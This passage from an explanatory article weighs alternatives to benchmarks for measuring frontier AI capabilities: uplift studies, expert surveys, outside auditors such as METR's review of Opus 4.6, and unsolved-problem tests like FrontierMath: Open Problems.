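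Money seems a smaller obstacle to building these tests than time. Companies can pay more people to write and attempt tasks in parallel, but somebody still has to think of a task that models can't do and check that they fail because the task is hard, not because the test is broken.

#### Studies with people, and expert opinion

Uplift studies measure how much better people do with AI than without it. They come closer to real use than a benchmark does, and the virology trial shows that they can remain useful for longer. But they often take months, and it is hard to keep conditions the same from one model to the next. In Anthropic's virology trials, participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, which may explain some of the difference in results. Trials of research productivity have a further problem because programmers are reluctant to work without AI.

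Asking experts is much cheaper and takes days. The Opus 4.6 survey did this poorly, but several of its faults would be easy to fix. METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage. Better wording can't remove the conflict of interest when a developer surveys its own staff. Independent forecasters don't have that conflict, but they may know too little about unreleased models to give a useful answer.

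#### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to internal evidence could avoid both problems. The Opus 4.6 review, an early trial of this approach, was slow. METR began on 6 March, a month after the model's release, and delivered its reviews on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it allowed METR to publish without redactions and to disclose throughout that a review was under way.

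Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. This could remove much of the delay, because the evaluators could follow a model during its development. It is probably the most promising substitute for ruling out automated research, since the relevant evidence is mostly internal. But the public would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing all of that evidence, and a veto would make those conclusions harder to trust.

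#### Unsolved problems

Researchers can also test AI on questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. A model can't have seen the answers in training, and testers don't have to pay people to set a human baseline. Burnham said the main difficulty is finding suitable problems, a task AI is not yet good at. Each problem also loses much of its value once someone publishes a solution, although testers can give a new batch to several models at once.

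Famous open problems are better for showing what AI can do than for ruling anything out. Junior researchers fail to solve them too, so a model's failure is almost no evidence about whether it could replace a junior researcher. A solution would be impressive, but it would come from a field where answers are much easier to check than in most research.

The METR researcher also argued that people who look to these substitutes for a better upper limit are assuming that AI is still below the dangerous level, so that a good enough measurement will be reassuring. If AI keeps improving, that assumption will eventually be false, and an accurate measurement will show that the model has crossed the threshold. When a developer can no longer rule out a capability, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether its tests have become too easy or its model has become able to do the job.
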